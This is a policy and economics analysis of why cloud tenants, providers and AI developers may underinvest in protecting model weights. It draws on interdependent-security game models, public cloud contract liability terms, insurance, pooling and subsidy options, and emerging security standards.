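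If an attacker takes over a careless tenant's account on a shared cloud and then gets through the isolation between tenants, the neighbours lose data too, but the careless tenant doesn't bear their losses. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* repeats an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop others from using that computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

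A careless provider can harm all of its tenants because it runs the hypervisor and the control plane. If a flaw there lets a thief copy a developer's weights, most of the loss falls on the developer. Anderson describes a similar case in banking. When a customer disputed a cash withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet, and the banks there became careless until fraud spread. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud because they spent the money better. Who bears the loss can therefore affect both how much companies spend on security and how effectively they spend it.

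Weak security by tenants and providers can also harm the public. If a thief steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, the victims may have no connection with the developer or its cloud provider. This danger remains even on dedicated machines, which the developer shares with no other tenants. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage adds in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a breach may never become public, so it can harm users and national security without harming the company.

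### A model of two tenants

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models how one party's carelessness affects another's willingness to pay for protection. Its first example is airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but have no time to screen bags that arrive from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and reached the plane through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it.

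The model can be applied to two tenants of a cloud. Each can protect itself at a cost of c, for example with better logins and monitoring. An unprotected tenant suffers a breach of its own with probability p. With probability q, a breach starts at an unprotected neighbour and spreads to the tenant, whether or not the tenant has protected itself. A breach costs the tenant L, and a second breach adds nothing. The tenant's expected cost is then:

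| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant protects | c | c + qL |
| Tenant does not | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) appears because the neighbour's breach adds to the loss only if the tenant has not already had a breach of its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is $1,000 million, p is 0.10, q is 0.05 and c is $120 million. In millions of dollars, the costs are:

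| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant protects | 120 | 170 |
| Tenant does not | 100 | 145 |

The tenant saves 20 by not protecting itself if its neighbour does, and 25 if its neighbour does not. It therefore stays unprotected in either case, and so does the neighbour. Each ends up with a cost of 145, compared with 120 if both had protected themselves.

Tenants spend too little on security because each ignores the benefit to its neighbour. If a tenant protects itself while its neighbour is unprotected, its own cost rises by 25 but the neighbour's falls by 45, from 145 to 100.

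A charge on unprotected tenants can change this. Protecting becomes the best choice, whatever the neighbour does, if the charge F satisfies

F > c − pL(1 − q) = 120 − 95 = 25.

With a $30 million charge, staying unprotected would cost a tenant $130 million or $175 million, compared with $120 million or $170 million for protecting. Both tenants would therefore protect themselves, and neither would pay the charge. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but someone would have to fund it.

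Kunreuther and Heal also consider making the careless party liable for the damage it passes on. An unprotected tenant next to a protected one would then face an expected cost of (p + q)L = $150 million, so it would rather pay $120 million for protection. They doubt this would work well in practice because proving where the damage started is expensive. Tracing the Lockerbie bomb to a particular bag took months of forensic work. On a cloud, the evidence is in logs that may be incomplete or belong to the provider.

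The tenants' problem is different if protection costs $97 million. If its neighbour is protected, a tenant pays $97 million with protection and $100 million without, so it protects itself too. If its neighbour is unprotected, it pays $147 million with protection and $145 million without, so it stays unprotected. There are now two stable outcomes: both tenants protect themselves, or neither does. When neither does, each pays $48 million more than if both did, but neither can lower its own costs by acting alone. A believable promise by one tenant to protect itself would be enough to get both protected, because the other would then save money by doing the same.

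With the other numbers unchanged, the outcome depends on the cost of protection as follows:

| Cost of protection | What the tenants do | Cheapest for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Below $95m | Both protect | Both protect |
| $95m to $100m | Both or neither | Both protect |
| $100m to $145m | Neither protects | Both protect |
| Above $145m | Neither protects | Neither protects |

The last column leaves out harm to the public. Suppose a developer on a dedicated machine, with no neighbours, can protect itself for $120 million. Its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it does not buy the protection. If a theft would also do $500 million of harm to the public, protection would prevent another $50 million of expected harm and would be worth its price. No agreement between tenants would correct this. Kunreuther and Heal make the same point about buildings. Owners may ignore the wider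 disruption that a collapse would cause, which Kunreuther and Heal see as a possible reason for building codes.

### Better isolation and attackers who rent

In the example, half of the breaches at an unprotected neighbour spread, since q is half of p. Suppose the provider improves its isolation so that only one in ten spreads, which lowers q to 0.01. At a protection cost of $120 million, two unprotected tenants now pay

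100 + 0.9 × 10 = $109 million each.

The tenants still don't protect themselves, but that is now the cheapest outcome for them. If protection costs $97 million, each tenant now protects itself whatever the other does, because the threshold pL(1 − q) has risen from $95 million to $99 million. In both cases, better isolation has removed the conflict between the tenants, but the public is still at risk because each unprotected tenant still has a 10% chance of losing its own weights.

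The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model cannot protect themselves from transferred bags, but a cloud tenant can buy some protection against its neighbours. Dedicated hosting and confidential computing each lower q for the tenant that buys them. With the original numbers, eliminating the neighbour's risk would be worth up to $50 million to a protected tenant and $45 million to an unprotected one.

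The neighbour's choice matters less if an attacker can rent an account. In the extreme case, an attacker reaches the tenant with probability q whatever the neighbour does. The tenant then always pays $170 million with protection and $145 million without. An agreement that both protect themselves would now cost each of them $25 million, instead of saving each $25 million as before. Real clouds are probably somewhere between these two cases, because some attacks require the attacker to be on the same host as the victim and some clusters are closed to strangers.

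In the extreme case, weak isolation still costs each unprotected tenant $45 million, and only the provider can improve isolation for everyone. Perfect isolation would be worth $450 million to ten such tenants, but the provider gains from it only to the extent that it can charge more or keep customers it would otherwise lose.

### Many tenants and attackers who choose

More tenants can make the problem much worse. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, a breach at any unprotected computer can spread to all the others. A tenant among n tenants then protects itself, even if nobody else does, only if

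c < pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

With the invented numbers, a tenant would pay at most $95 million for protection if there are two tenants, about $63 million if there are ten and about $8 million if there are fifty. Protection is worth less with more tenants because a breach is more likely to come through one of the others anyway.

In a cloud, the number of tenants at risk depends on the attack. Kunreuther and Heal compare computer networks with fires in apartment buildings, which normally damage only the floor where they start and those nearby. An escape from a container similarly threatens only the tenants on one host, who may be few, but a break-in at the control plane could threaten every tenant in the cloud.

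*Game Theoretic Modeling of Security and Interdependency in a Public Cloud* (Kamhoua, Kwiat and colleagues, 2014) models a public cloud with two tenants and an attacker who picks one of them. The attacker first breaks into that tenant's virtual machine and may then use it to take over the hypervisor and everything that runs on it. A small tenant can reason that the attacker will go for the larger one anyway, and save its money. The large tenant invests more often, but an attacker can still reach it through its neighbour's weak machine. Kamhoua and colleagues found no stable outcome in which all tenants fully invest. They deliberately left out the provider's own mistakes, which mattered more than neighbouring tenants did in several of the known incidents.

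Attackers who choose among targets can also make companies spend too much on security. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may rob the house next door, so the alarm harms the neighbours. According to *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017), security measures that harm others in this way lead to over-investment. A developer that advertises strong defences might similarly divert thieves to a rival, which might then spend more on its own.

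Hidden precautions, by contrast, help protect others. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of LoJack, a concealed device for finding stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had it, so it protected other cars as well, and the owners who paid for it received less than 10% of the total benefit. Undisclosed monitoring by a developer might also deter thieves from targeting its rivals.

*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) combines both effects. Better security at one company reduces the spread of a breach but pushes the attacker towards another company. When the companies depended heavily on one another, they invested far too little if decisions were divided among a moderate number of them, but could come close to the best outcome if decisions were divided among many. Sharing is therefore likely, but not certain, to lead to too little spending.

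### Free riding

Tenants also depend on work that benefits them all, such as testing shared software. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the incentive to leave this work to others depends on whether security is determined by the total effort, the lowest individual effort or the highest.

Total effort matters when many tenants test the same large program, such as Kubernetes, and each finds different flaws. Suppose that ten tenants would each lose $100 million if the program failed, and that x million dollars of testing reduces the chance of failure to e⁻ˣ. A single tenant minimises

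100e⁻ˣ + x,

which gives x = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so it spends $4.6 million and accepts a 1% chance of failure. The other nine see that further testing would cost them more than it saved them, and contribute nothing. All ten together would minimise 1,000e⁻ˣ + x. They would spend $6.9 million, and the chance of failure would be only 0.1%. Adding more tenants would raise the ideal amount but not the actual one.

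In this case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, even if another party could do it more cheaply. A developer with very valuable weights might pay for a complicated workaround for a flaw that the provider could have fixed for much less. Varian proposes that whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply should pay for everyone else's losses.

When any member's stolen login gives access to a closed cluster's shared network, the cluster is only as secure as its least careful member. No member gains by being more careful than that one, so all of them settle at the level of the member with the least to gain from security relative to its costs. A larger cluster is more likely to include a member who finds security expensive. Charging members for losses regardless of fault does not generally work here, and Varian recommends a required standard of care, with liability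 for those who fall short. It also helps if members can see what the others have done, because members who decide one after another reach the highest stable level of security.

Security depends on the best effort when several companies audit the same small piece of firmware. If the most thorough audit finds everything the others would have found, the others are wasted. One company should do the work and publish the result, but each would prefer to wait for another. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to support research on confidential computing and publicly documented security designs, partly because companies may not capture the full benefit of such work.

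### Security that buyers cannot judge

A provider would have more reason to invest if tenants could recognise good security and pay more for it. Anderson explains the difficulty with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Half of the cars for sale are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average of $2,000. At that price only owners of bad cars will sell. When buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000 and nobody sells a good car.

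Cloud providers can also spend too little on security. A provider that checks every server's firmware between customers has higher costs than one that skips the work, and customers can rarely see the difference. Researchers had to rent the same server twice to expose IBM's incomplete cleaning, which most customers will not do before signing a contract. Customers can easily compare prices and speed, so providers have more reason to compete on those.

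Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson found that whether it works depends on who pays the evaluator. The US government carried out its early "Orange Book" evaluations of computer systems itself and relied on the results. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller chose and paid the evaluator, so sellers had a reason to look for a lenient one. The Common Criteria approach did not prove satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases in which Anderson was involved. His experience is more than twenty years old, but the same conflict of interest can arise whenever a cloud provider hires its own auditor.

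Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security may know as little about its quality as buyers do, unlike the sellers in the used-car story, who know which cars are bad. It cites a survey, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly all firms rated their security controls equally effective, regardless of how much they spent or how many incidents they had. Microsoft's inability to explain how it lost its signing key supports this argument. If providers don't know how good their security is, making them disclose what they know won't help much, and tests by skilled attackers would be more useful.

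Attestation provides some of the missing information, but it doesn't show how well the provider guards the building.

### Reasons to spend enough anyway

Developers have a lot to lose. In the two-tenant example, protection at $120 million becomes worthwhile regardless of the neighbour once the tenant's loss L exceeds

120 / (0.10 × 0.95) ≈ $1,263 million.

A theft could well cost a leading developer more than that. Brundage also notes that a major incident could ruin a company's reputation and slow it down far more than precautions would.

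A small neighbour still has no financial reason to protect itself. Suppose the developer would lose $5,000 million and the neighbour only $100 million. The neighbour's expected loss is $10 million, so it won't spend $120 million on protection. Its lack of protection adds 0.05 × 5,000 = $250 million to the developer's expected loss. The developer would gain by paying for the neighbour's protection, but it normally doesn't know who its neighbours are. It can more easily move to dedicated machines.

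Security is also a heavy burden for developers, mainly because it slows them down. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the research. Brundage estimated in 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and he considered a measure that slowed research by half "simply untenable" for a company. But part of this burden comes from falling behind rivals, who benefit as a result. If all developers adopted the same measure, none would fall behind because of it. Each developer therefore has reason to see security as a heavier burden than it would be for the industry as a whole.

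The provider can correct tenants' mistakes more easily than any tenant can. It can require strong logins, choose safe default settings, put each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine and charge more for risky configurations. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* notes that a company managing security for many clients can take into account how they affect one another. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could do something similar by requiring its members to screen bags and refuse transfers from airlines that don't.

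I think this is the best argument against expecting serious under-investment between tenants, because a cloud already has a manager with power over everyone on it. It is less convincing for the provider's own security. Tenants' losses hurt the provider financially only if tenants leave or make it compensate them, and contracts can limit that compensation. Tenants may not notice poor security, and a developer that has committed to spending tens of billions of dollars cannot easily leave. Strict rules can also drive away small customers who mainly want a low price. A provider also has little more financial reason than a developer to consider harm to the public.

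### Evidence from outside the models

Most of the support for the claim that tenants and providers spend too little on security comes from theory. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) reports that most studies calculate how much selfish participants would spend in a model and compare this with the best possible amount. Such studies show that under-spending follows from the model's assumptions, but not that those assumptions fit a particular cloud.

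Government agencies and industry groups in other fields have set up systems to enforce security standards because they, too, believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven of these systems in the United States, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems are a useful precedent, but they do not show how much protection was missing. Mitch and colleagues also warn that correcting under-investment with overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

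The closest field test concerns ordinary websites. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues studied 1,259 companies that host many customers' websites on the same servers. They could not observe how much effort each company put into security, so they scanned 442,684 web domains for 15 outward signs of it, such as up-to-date software, and compared the results with records of phishing and malware.

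The hosting companies clearly influenced how well their customers' software was patched, even for programs that customers could often update themselves. In the statistical model, a company that moved from the worst tenth to the best tenth in web application security would have about a quarter as many phishing incidents. This supports the idea that a provider can raise security for all its tenants. But after allowing for company size, the security measures explained only 10% to 19% of the differences in abuse between companies. Careful hosting companies may also attract careful customers, which would make the companies' influence look larger than it is.

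The scans also found that software in the shared layers was more often unpatched than the customers' own programs. Among installations whose version could be identified, 87% of web servers and 70% of administration panels lacked the latest patches, compared with 35% of the systems that customers use to edit their sites. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suggest that attackers may target the lower layers less often, in which case the hosting companies' choice to leave them unpatched could be reasonable.

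The study did not test whether a breach at one customer spread to another, or whether anyone spent too little on security. No comparable study seems to exist for AI clouds, and this one would be hard to repeat there. Outsiders cannot scan a provider's hypervisor for old software the way they can scan a public website, and there is no public list of weight thefts like the lists of phishing sites.

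## Who pays for protection and for a theft?

Under the public terms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, a developer whose weights are stolen bears nearly all of the loss, even if the provider's mistake let the thief in. Developers and providers share the cost of prevention and try to recover it from their customers.

### What protection costs

Cloud providers publish prices for reserved hosts and confidential virtual machines, but a developer that commits to spending billions of dollars negotiates its own prices. Many other protections have no public price.

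| Protection | Who pays first | What is known about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hosts or accelerators | Tenant | Almost nothing extra for a model that fills them; up to ten times the bill for one that needs a tenth |
| Confidential computing | Whoever pays for the machine time | A few percent of output at best, a third or more at worst |
| Isolation, firmware checks, guards and locks | Provider | Not public |
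| Outside audits of the provider | Usually the provider | Not public, but many customers can use the same audit |
| Security staff and slower research | Developer | Not public |
| Reaching SL3 or higher | Developer and provider | No public estimate seems to exist |

A slowdown from confidential computing is fairly easy to convert into money. If protection cuts a machine's output by a share s, the developer needs s / (1 − s) more machine time to serve the same customers. On a computing bill of $1,000 million a year, three of the slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured would cost:

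- $31 million at 3% (eight accelerators, long answers);
- $163 million at 14% (the same machine, short answers);
- $515 million at 34% (a small model on one accelerator, with standard software).

A developer with a bill of this size can easily afford engineers to tune the software. A company with a bill of $1 million would save less than $500,000 by going from 34% to 3%, which might not pay for the engineers. So protection will probably take a larger share of a small developer's budget.

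The cost of SL3 would be hard to estimate even with access to a developer's accounts, because some measures have no separate price. For example, if two people must approve access to the weights and this delays an experiment by a day, most of the cost would come from the delay.

Audits are one expense that customers can share. GSA's *Cloud Security*, a guide from the US government's purchasing agency, describes a federal programme called FedRAMP, whose principle is "do once, use many times". An assessor checks a cloud service, and every agency can rely on the result for the provider's part of the work instead of paying for the same assessment again. Each agency must still check its own settings. GSA says that sharing reduces cost, time and labour, but gives no figures.

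### Who ends up paying

The party that pays first may not bear the cost in the end. A developer that rents a cluster pays for the extra machine time. If the provider runs the model in its own catalogue, the provider pays for the extra machines but can recover the cost through the price per token or its agreement with the developer.

Under its public customer agreement, AWS can raise or add fees with 30 days' notice (AWS, 2026). Under Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement, prices generally stay fixed for customers who commit to a quantity in advance, but Microsoft can change pay-as-you-go prices at any time by giving notice. A provider can therefore pass new security costs on to small customers quickly, but may have to wait years to pass them on to a developer with a long contract.

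Who bears the cost of a new protection also depends on competition. A developer that alone pays for the protection may lose customers if it raises its prices. If all its rivals have to pay for it too, they can all charge more, and the users of AI models bear most of the cost.

### The shared responsibility model

GSA explains that the shared responsibility model divides security tasks between provider and customer according to what the customer buys. A customer that rents virtual machines looks after the operating system and everything running on it, while the provider looks after the hypervisor, the hardware and the building. On a managed platform, the provider normally runs the operating system as well. A customer that buys finished software usually controls only its accounts, settings and data.

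A model in a cloud catalogue doesn't fit this division well, because the developer who owns it is neither the cloud provider nor the user. The NIST draft on AI data centres counts the model's owner as a third party with security duties, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes. The user can't protect the weights because it has no access to them, and the developer may not control the machines that run them. The developer and the provider have to agree on who does what, and their contracts are private.

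### What the public contracts offer

AWS promises to implement "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but it provides its services "as is" and gives no warranty that content will be secure. Customers must configure the services properly and protect their accounts. Unless AWS has broken the agreement, they are also responsible for whatever anyone does in their accounts, with or without permission. A developer is therefore unlikely to get compensation from AWS if someone uses a stolen login to take its weights.

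All three providers set a liability cap, a contract term that limits how much one party owes the other for a loss. They also exclude liability for some kinds of loss.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft (Online Subscription Agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Reasonable measures to help customers secure content | Technical, organisational and physical measures to protect customer data | Only the duties in the agreement, its attached terms and the law |
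| Cap | 12 months' fees for the services that gave rise to the liability | 12 months' fees for its cloud services | 12 months' fees for the service concerned |
| Excluded losses | Value of the customer's content; lost profits, revenue, customers and goodwill; indirect losses | Lost revenue, profits, savings and goodwill; indirect losses | Lost revenue and profits; loss of business information; indirect losses |
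| Main exceptions | Certain third-party claims; liability that the law does not allow AWS to limit | Fraud; third-party claims; infringing the other side's intellectual property | Third-party claims; violating the other side's intellectual property |

The Microsoft agreement in the table dates from 2019. Another contract, the Microsoft Customer Agreement, which the reseller NexusTek has posted in an undated copy, removes the liability limits for breaches of confidentiality but keeps them for customer data. It defines customer data to include all files that a customer supplies through the online services, so the cap would still apply to weights that a developer uploads, even if they are secret.

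The intellectual property exception in Google Cloud's and Microsoft's terms would probably apply if the provider copied a developer's weights for its own use. It probably wouldn't apply if the provider carelessly let someone else copy them, because the thief would be infringing the developer's rights. AWS has no such exception, but it does not limit liability to customers in the European Union for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A developer there could recover more if it proved conduct much worse than an ordinary mistake.

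The law can also override a contract elsewhere. In September 2025, AWS revised its liability and indemnification sections to mention limits imposed by law, according to AWS's *Recent changes*.

Disputes may also stay hidden from the public, because AWS's American customers must take most claims to private arbitration. Each customer has to claim separately, so if ten developers lost weights through the same flaw, each might have to pay its own experts to prove the same facts.

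### A $5 billion theft

The exclusions can matter more than the cap. In an invented example, a flaw in the provider's storage service leads to a theft that costs a developer $5 billion. Lost sales and the reduced value of the model make up $4.9 billion of this, and the other $100 million is spent on investigating the theft, replacing keys and moving to new machines. The developer has paid the provider $1 billion in the past year, including $20 million for storage.

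If the provider is at fault and an arbitrator accepts the $100 million as direct losses, the developer can recover

min(direct losses, cap).

AWS's cap is probably $20 million, because it is based on fees for the services that gave rise to the liability. The developer would then recover 0.4% of its loss. Google's cap appears to be based on fees for its cloud services as a group, which would make it $1,000 million. The developer would then recover all $100 million of its direct losses, but that is still 2% of the total. Removing the cap would not help, because Google's terms would still exclude the other $4,900 million.

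These terms give the provider little financial reason to prevent the theft. If better isolation reduced the yearly chance of it by one percentage point, the total expected loss would fall by

0.01 × $5,000 million = $50 million.

The provider could expect to pay only $0.2 million less in compensation under AWS's terms, or $1 million less under Google's. The provider would also be less likely to lose the customer, which could matter more.

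Large developers negotiate private terms, so the example may not describe theirs. Caps vary between contracts. Law Insider, a database of contracts, lists two agreements with Microsoft that set the cap at 24 times the monthly fee and seven that use the usual 12 months of fees.

For the largest developers, a cap based on fees could be very high. Anthropic has committed to paying Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $11 billion a year, more than twice the loss in the example. With a cap that high, Anthropic would gain much more by negotiating away the exclusion of lost profits and of the value of its content than by raising the cap. It isn't publicly known whether it has done so.

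### A co-tenant with no contract

If an attacker enters through a careless tenant and steals another tenant's weights, the victim generally cannot sue the careless tenant for breaking the provider's rules. The two tenants have contracts with the provider but not with each other, and AWS and Google Cloud both state that outsiders generally gain no rights under a customer's agreement.

The neighbour could sue the careless tenant for negligence. The liability caps would not apply, since they only limit what a provider and its own customer owe each other. But the neighbour would have to show that the tenant owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused the loss. Courts in the United States and England are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between parties with no contract. The tenant could also argue that the provider's isolation should have stopped the attack, and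 the tenant might be too small to pay damages.

The neighbour's other option is to claim against the provider under the neighbour's own contract, subject to the cap and the exclusions. The provider may then be able to recover what it paid from the careless tenant. AWS's customers agree to cover, without a cap, AWS's losses from third-party claims about their use of the services, including any activity in their accounts. Google's equivalent term does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Google's own breach of the agreement.

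Even on AWS's terms, the careless tenant pays for very little of the harm this way. If the neighbour loses $1 billion but can recover only $5 million from AWS, AWS can pass that $5 million and its legal costs on to the tenant. The neighbour bears the other $995 million.

### The dispute over insiders at cloud providers

A developer's public promises about security can also be unclear about its providers. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the company would manage catastrophic risks. At the time, the company promised in the policy strong protection against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams".

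Habryka reasoned that this must include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose ordinary data centres hold Claude's weights. With a senior executive's support, a team there would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty. He put the chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at around 6%. He didn't think Anthropic had been especially reckless, but he thought the policy should be applied as written.

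Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the same security standard in its cloud deployments as everywhere else. He later pointed to an update from that May, which had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the policy. The policy defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

They then disagreed about the meaning of "insider". Holden, also from Anthropic, took it to include people at partner companies, which would put the theft Habryka described outside the policy. Habryka said everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Holden's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers would expect.

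Holden answered that he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights, and did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had it. He wasn't sure why the policy mentioned access to systems instead. His reading helped Habryka's case, because under it a data centre manager who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion would not apply. Holden guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but wasn't confident. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

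Another commenter defended the cloud providers, noting that Amazon's Nitro System gives its staff no way to read customers' data. This is a good answer to theft by one dishonest technician, but a weaker one to Habryka's scenario, because a senior executive might be able to order a change to the software that keeps staff out. The physical attacks on memory published in 2025 also support Habryka's general point about access to hardware. But he did not show that anyone could extract Claude's weights from the machines that hold them, so "without much difficulty" may be too strong.

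Critics also said such a theft would be a serious crime and could cost the provider far more than it gained. The provider's contract might not protect it either, because under Google's and Microsoft's public terms, the cap and the exclusions would probably not apply if a provider copied a developer's weights for its own use. But members of the public cannot use those contracts to claim for harm from a theft, and a voluntary policy gives them no obvious right to compensation if the developer fails to follow it.

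Anthropic has since replaced the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Habryka and Holden argued about. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old policy required specific safety and security measures at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. They report that Anthropic now thinks some of the old commitments make sense only under certain conditions.

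### Liability for the party that could prevent the loss

Varian proposes that whoever can reduce a risk most cheaply should pay for everyone's losses. This would change who pays in several common cases. The middle column below is a judgement about who could usually prevent the loss most cheaply.

| Cause of the loss | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply | Who mostly pays on the public terms |
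|---|---|---|
| Stolen login without multifactor authentication | Tenant, or a provider that requires stronger logins | Tenant |
| Escape from a container on a shared host | Provider | Harmed tenant |
| Flaw in the control plane | Provider | Harmed tenant |
| Firmware left by an earlier customer | Provider | Harmed tenant |
| Flaw in a chip's memory | Chip maker | Harmed tenant |
| Criminal use of a stolen model | Developer and provider | Victims of the crime |

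Making the provider liable for its tenants' losses works well when one repair by the provider replaces many by the tenants. If the provider can fix a flaw for $10 million, and each of 50 tenants would otherwise have to spend $2 million to work around it, the provider's repair saves $90 million. Liability gives the provider a strong reason to make that repair.

The best objection is that the developer may be unable to prove what caused the theft. A developer with weights on three clouds may not know which one they leaked from, and even Microsoft could not establish how it lost its signing key. A court could require the provider to prove that its systems were not at fault, just as American banks bear the burden of proof when customers dispute withdrawals. But a provider with incomplete logs would then pay for some thefts that the developer's staff had caused, and the developer would have less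 reason to be careful.

There is also a reasonable argument for capping a provider's liability, since the provider often doesn't know what a customer's files are worth. If it had to cover any loss in full, it would probably raise prices for everyone, and companies that store ordinary records would help pay to protect frontier models.

Parcel companies deal with this by offering limited compensation by default and charging more to customers who declare a higher value. A cloud provider could do the same. If the yearly chance of a theft through its own fault were 0.5%, cover for weights with a declared value of $1,000 million would cost at least

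0.005 × $1,000 million = $5 million.

The provider would then have a reason to reduce that chance. The developer would still have to prove the cause, but the two could agree in advance which logs the provider must keep.

### Insurance priced on controls

An insurer can pay for a developer's loss without first establishing who was at fault, and it can reward good security in advance by charging a lower premium. If a policy covers $200 million and better controls cut the yearly chance of a claim from 10% to 2%, the expected payment falls from $20 million to $4 million a year. If the insurer lowers the premium by the full $16 million, a developer will buy controls that cost up to that much a year. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, insured developers have less reason to buy the controls than they had without insurance.

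The largest losses may be impossible to insure. Cyber policies typically pay for investigations, business interruptions and legal claims, but not for the reduced value of stolen secrets. Many policies also exclude acts of war, which could leave a developer arguing with its insurer about whether a foreign government was behind the theft.

Shared clouds also make insurance harder, because many claims can depend on one flaw in a control plane. An insurer with 100 such policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim, expects to pay $200 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will usually pay close to that. If they all depend on the same flaw, it will probably pay nothing for decades and then owe $20 billion at once. The insurer would have to hold a very large reserve for that year, or refuse to cover the shared flaw.

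Insurance also does little for the public unless the developer is liable for other people's losses, because otherwise the developer has no need to insure against those losses.

### Mutual pools

American nuclear operators share the cost of very large accidents. Each buys insurance for its own reactors, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, up to a maximum per reactor. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safe the others' reactors are. AI developers could set up a similar pool for thefts of weights.

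There may be too few AI developers to pool losses the way US nuclear reactor operators do. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so an uncovered loss of $5 billion comes to about $56 million per reactor. In a pool of five developers, each would owe $1 billion, and a member whose own carelessness caused the theft would pay only a fifth of the loss. The same three cloud providers might also hold most of the members' weights, so one flaw could hit several members at once, and they would have to pay each other when all of them needed money.

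Letting the cloud providers join would bring in the companies that could prevent such a flaw. It would add only a few members, though, and providers might object to covering a developer's mistakes.

### Public subsidy

A subsidy can pay for protection that benefits the public but costs a developer more than it saves. In the earlier example of a developer on a dedicated machine, protection cost the developer $20 million more than it saved, but prevented $50 million of expected harm to others. A $21 million subsidy would be enough to make the developer buy it.

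Governments may pay companies for protection they would have bought anyway. Suppose ten developers each claim the $21 million, and eight of them had already decided to buy the protection because they had more to lose. The government then spends $210 million to protect two more developers, which prevents $100 million of expected harm to the public. It could ask for proof that a developer needs the money, but that would give every developer a reason to exaggerate its costs or delay its spending.

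The objection is weaker for work that no single company has much reason to fund, such as public tests of widely used firmware or a prototype of RAND's secure data centre. If a government paid for this work once, it could publish much of the result, which would also help smaller developers that could not afford the work.

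## Can shared standards and pooled schemes close the gap?

A security standard is a published list of measures, called controls, that companies can adopt and outsiders can check. A control might require two people to approve any copying of model weights. A common standard could reduce under-spending on shared clouds without lawsuits or subsidies, because it helps buyers recognise good security and gives tenants some assurance about the other tenants.

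*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, argues that a standard would let companies credibly show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. If customers trusted a certificate based on that standard, a careful provider could charge them for work they cannot see, such as firmware checks. Insurers could use the certificate to set premiums, and a mutual pool could use it to decide whom to admit.

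A standard also saves each company from having to work out how to secure AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that developers and data centre operators either treat AI clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

### A rule for admission

In the earlier two-tenant example, neither tenant buys protection, and each has an expected cost of $145 million, compared with $120 million if both protected themselves. Suppose one provider admits only tenants that meet a standard, while a rival admits anyone. A tenant would prefer the first provider, because its expected cost there is $25 million lower.

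Once admitted, the tenant could save $20 million by quietly dropping its protection while its neighbour keeps paying. Suppose the provider catches such a tenant with probability d and expels it, which costs the tenant X million dollars. Cheating does not pay if

d × X > 20.

If expulsion costs $80 million, the provider has to catch more than one cheat in four. The rule therefore only works with regular checks.

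A small tenant with little to lose would leave for a cheaper cloud, so a provider might apply the strictest rule only to a cluster reserved for developers. On an open cloud, a rule for tenants does little to stop an attacker who rents an account, since the attacker may be able to meet it too. The provider's own isolation must also meet the standard.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that a company that invests heavily in security when its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage, which a common standard would largely remove.

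### The current documents

Several of the new documents build on Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the catalogue to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls to be introduced step by step within six to 12 months.

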